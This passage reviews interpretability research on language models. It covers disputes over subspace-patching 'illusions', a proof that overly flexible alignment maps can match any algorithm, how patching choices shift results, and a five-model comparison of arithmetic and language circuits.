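In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that these swaps reveal real facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the test of removing the ignored part can rule out a genuine representation.

Their example is the original toy network, in which the third entry of the vector carries the number. The base vector is (17, 0, 17), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. Both sides accept that the third entry really carries the number, but its direction has a component that does not affect the output. Under Wu and colleagues' method, removing that component leaves only 20% of the effect, so swapping in 21 changes the output from 17 to 17.8 instead of 21.

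The 20% loss comes from leaving the remaining direction shorter than before. A subspace swap uses a direction of length one, which gives the full output of 21. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but it removes the loss entirely. Rescaling also removes the loss for the misleading diagonal, because a single output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The test does work in the two-neuron version, because it leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both prompts.

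The critics' objections to Makelov and colleagues' experiments are stronger. The intervention changed 4.2% of answers, which the critics read as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a logit shift can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. If a model's probability for one of two names falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference between the names falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three components that each had such an effect would together change the answer.

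Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on recalled facts, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may simply make the model return the donor's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Makelov and colleagues advise searching the residual stream, because every update to a position passes through it. Feucht and colleagues and Juan and colleagues did this for numbers. A swap at layer 18 of Llama is especially hard to bypass, because by then the model can finish an addition with little more information from other positions reaching the last token.

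### Any network, any algorithm

DAS rotates the vector before swapping part of it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the rotation can be replaced by any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that solves the same task.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all information about the input, and that every layer's vector could be set to produce any output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

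Column addition shows why so much freedom is a problem. If every prompt produces a distinct vector, a sufficiently flexible function can identify both 17 + 35 and 21 + 42 from their vectors. It can then map the swapped coordinates to any vector that makes the model output 42, the expected answer to 17 + 35 without the carry. The function could do this for every pair of prompts, even if the model added by rotating angles and had no carry.

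Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions, which reached an IIA of 100% on the task with two names in Pythia models with random weights. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer function matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The IIA of rotations tracked the model's accuracy much more closely, but was sometimes higher.

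A search limited to rotations can fail, as it did for the carry in Llama. A rotation treats all vectors alike and can't store a separate rule for each prompt, so success on many new pairs gives some evidence about how the model arranges its vectors. This assumes that the quantity has its own linear subspace. The numbers need not lie on a line within that subspace, since a rotation can expose the plane of a digit circle or all the directions of a helix. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Very wide networks can also give a rotation enough freedom to succeed by accident.

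Testing on new items is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible functions scored poorly. This is a reason to use different additions in the training and test sets, as Juan and colleagues did, and not just different pairings of the same additions.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combine several safeguards in studying how models keep facts apart from beliefs and fictions. They use a linear subspace, count only how far it outperforms a baseline and random directions, and test it on kinds of context it was not trained on. Using probes for sums to steer a model's answers about months comes close to that last test.

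### Patching choices that move the result

Activation patching without a trained subspace avoids the problem of overly flexible maps, but it involves other choices, such as how to corrupt the input. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the operands gave a peak in the MLPs up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication, and for factual recall, adding noise gave the sharper peak.

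In the task where GPT-2 small is given a year and must produce a later one, replacement and noise identified mostly different attention heads. Replacement gave a clear pattern that matched earlier work on this task, while noise gave a scattered one.

Patching several neighbouring layers at once can exaggerate the peak in the measured effect. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching three, five and ten MLPs together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the effects from patching each MLP separately. The layers may work together, or the joint patch may block other information from passing between them, so the result applies only to the patched layers as a group.

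Results also depend on which token is changed. In the task with two names, changing the repeated name at its second occurrence revealed at most one of the three heads known to copy the answer, but changing both names where they first appear revealed all three with most measures. Likewise, in arithmetic, replacing the operator traces different information from replacing an operand, so two experiments can identify different "addition heads" without contradicting each other.

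### Arithmetic and language circuits in five models

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in each of five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how important each connection between components was, and kept the top 2.5% as the task's circuit. They then ran each task with another task's circuit intact and all other connections set to their values on a second prompt. A score of 0 means performance was no better than running the model on the second prompt, and 1 means it matched the full model. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B.

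| Circuit taken from | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Subject–verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Calculation in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Writing a formula in words | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Naming a category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

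The circuits for calculations in digits and in words can replace each other with little loss in performance. This adds to the evidence that the two notations share mechanisms, although de Varda and colleagues found that most of the important neurons differ. Kisako and colleagues also found low overlap between most circuits when they simply counted shared connections, and suggest that a few important connections may serve many tasks.

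They conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits, but the separation is much clearer in one direction. The calculation circuit is almost useless for naming categories (0.05 against 0.79), while the category circuit recovers 59% of the calculation circuit's performance on calculation, though only 22% in Gemma-2-2B. Testing a random set of connections of the same size would show how much of this performance is specific to either task.

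A circuit's score measures how well it reproduces the model's own preferences, so a high score also doesn't imply that the model answers correctly. Qwen3-1.7B got 43.2% of the agreement sentences right, yet its agreement circuit scored 1.04.

Scoring only the first token particularly affects one of the arithmetic tasks. The model is asked which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first and should answer "2 * 5", but the main experiments scored only the 2. With this scoring, the circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories in Qwen3-8B scored 0.31 to 0.35 on the task, more than half of the 0.57 for the task's own circuit. When Kisako and colleagues scored the complete answer, the scores of all three circuits fell relative to that of the task's own circuit.
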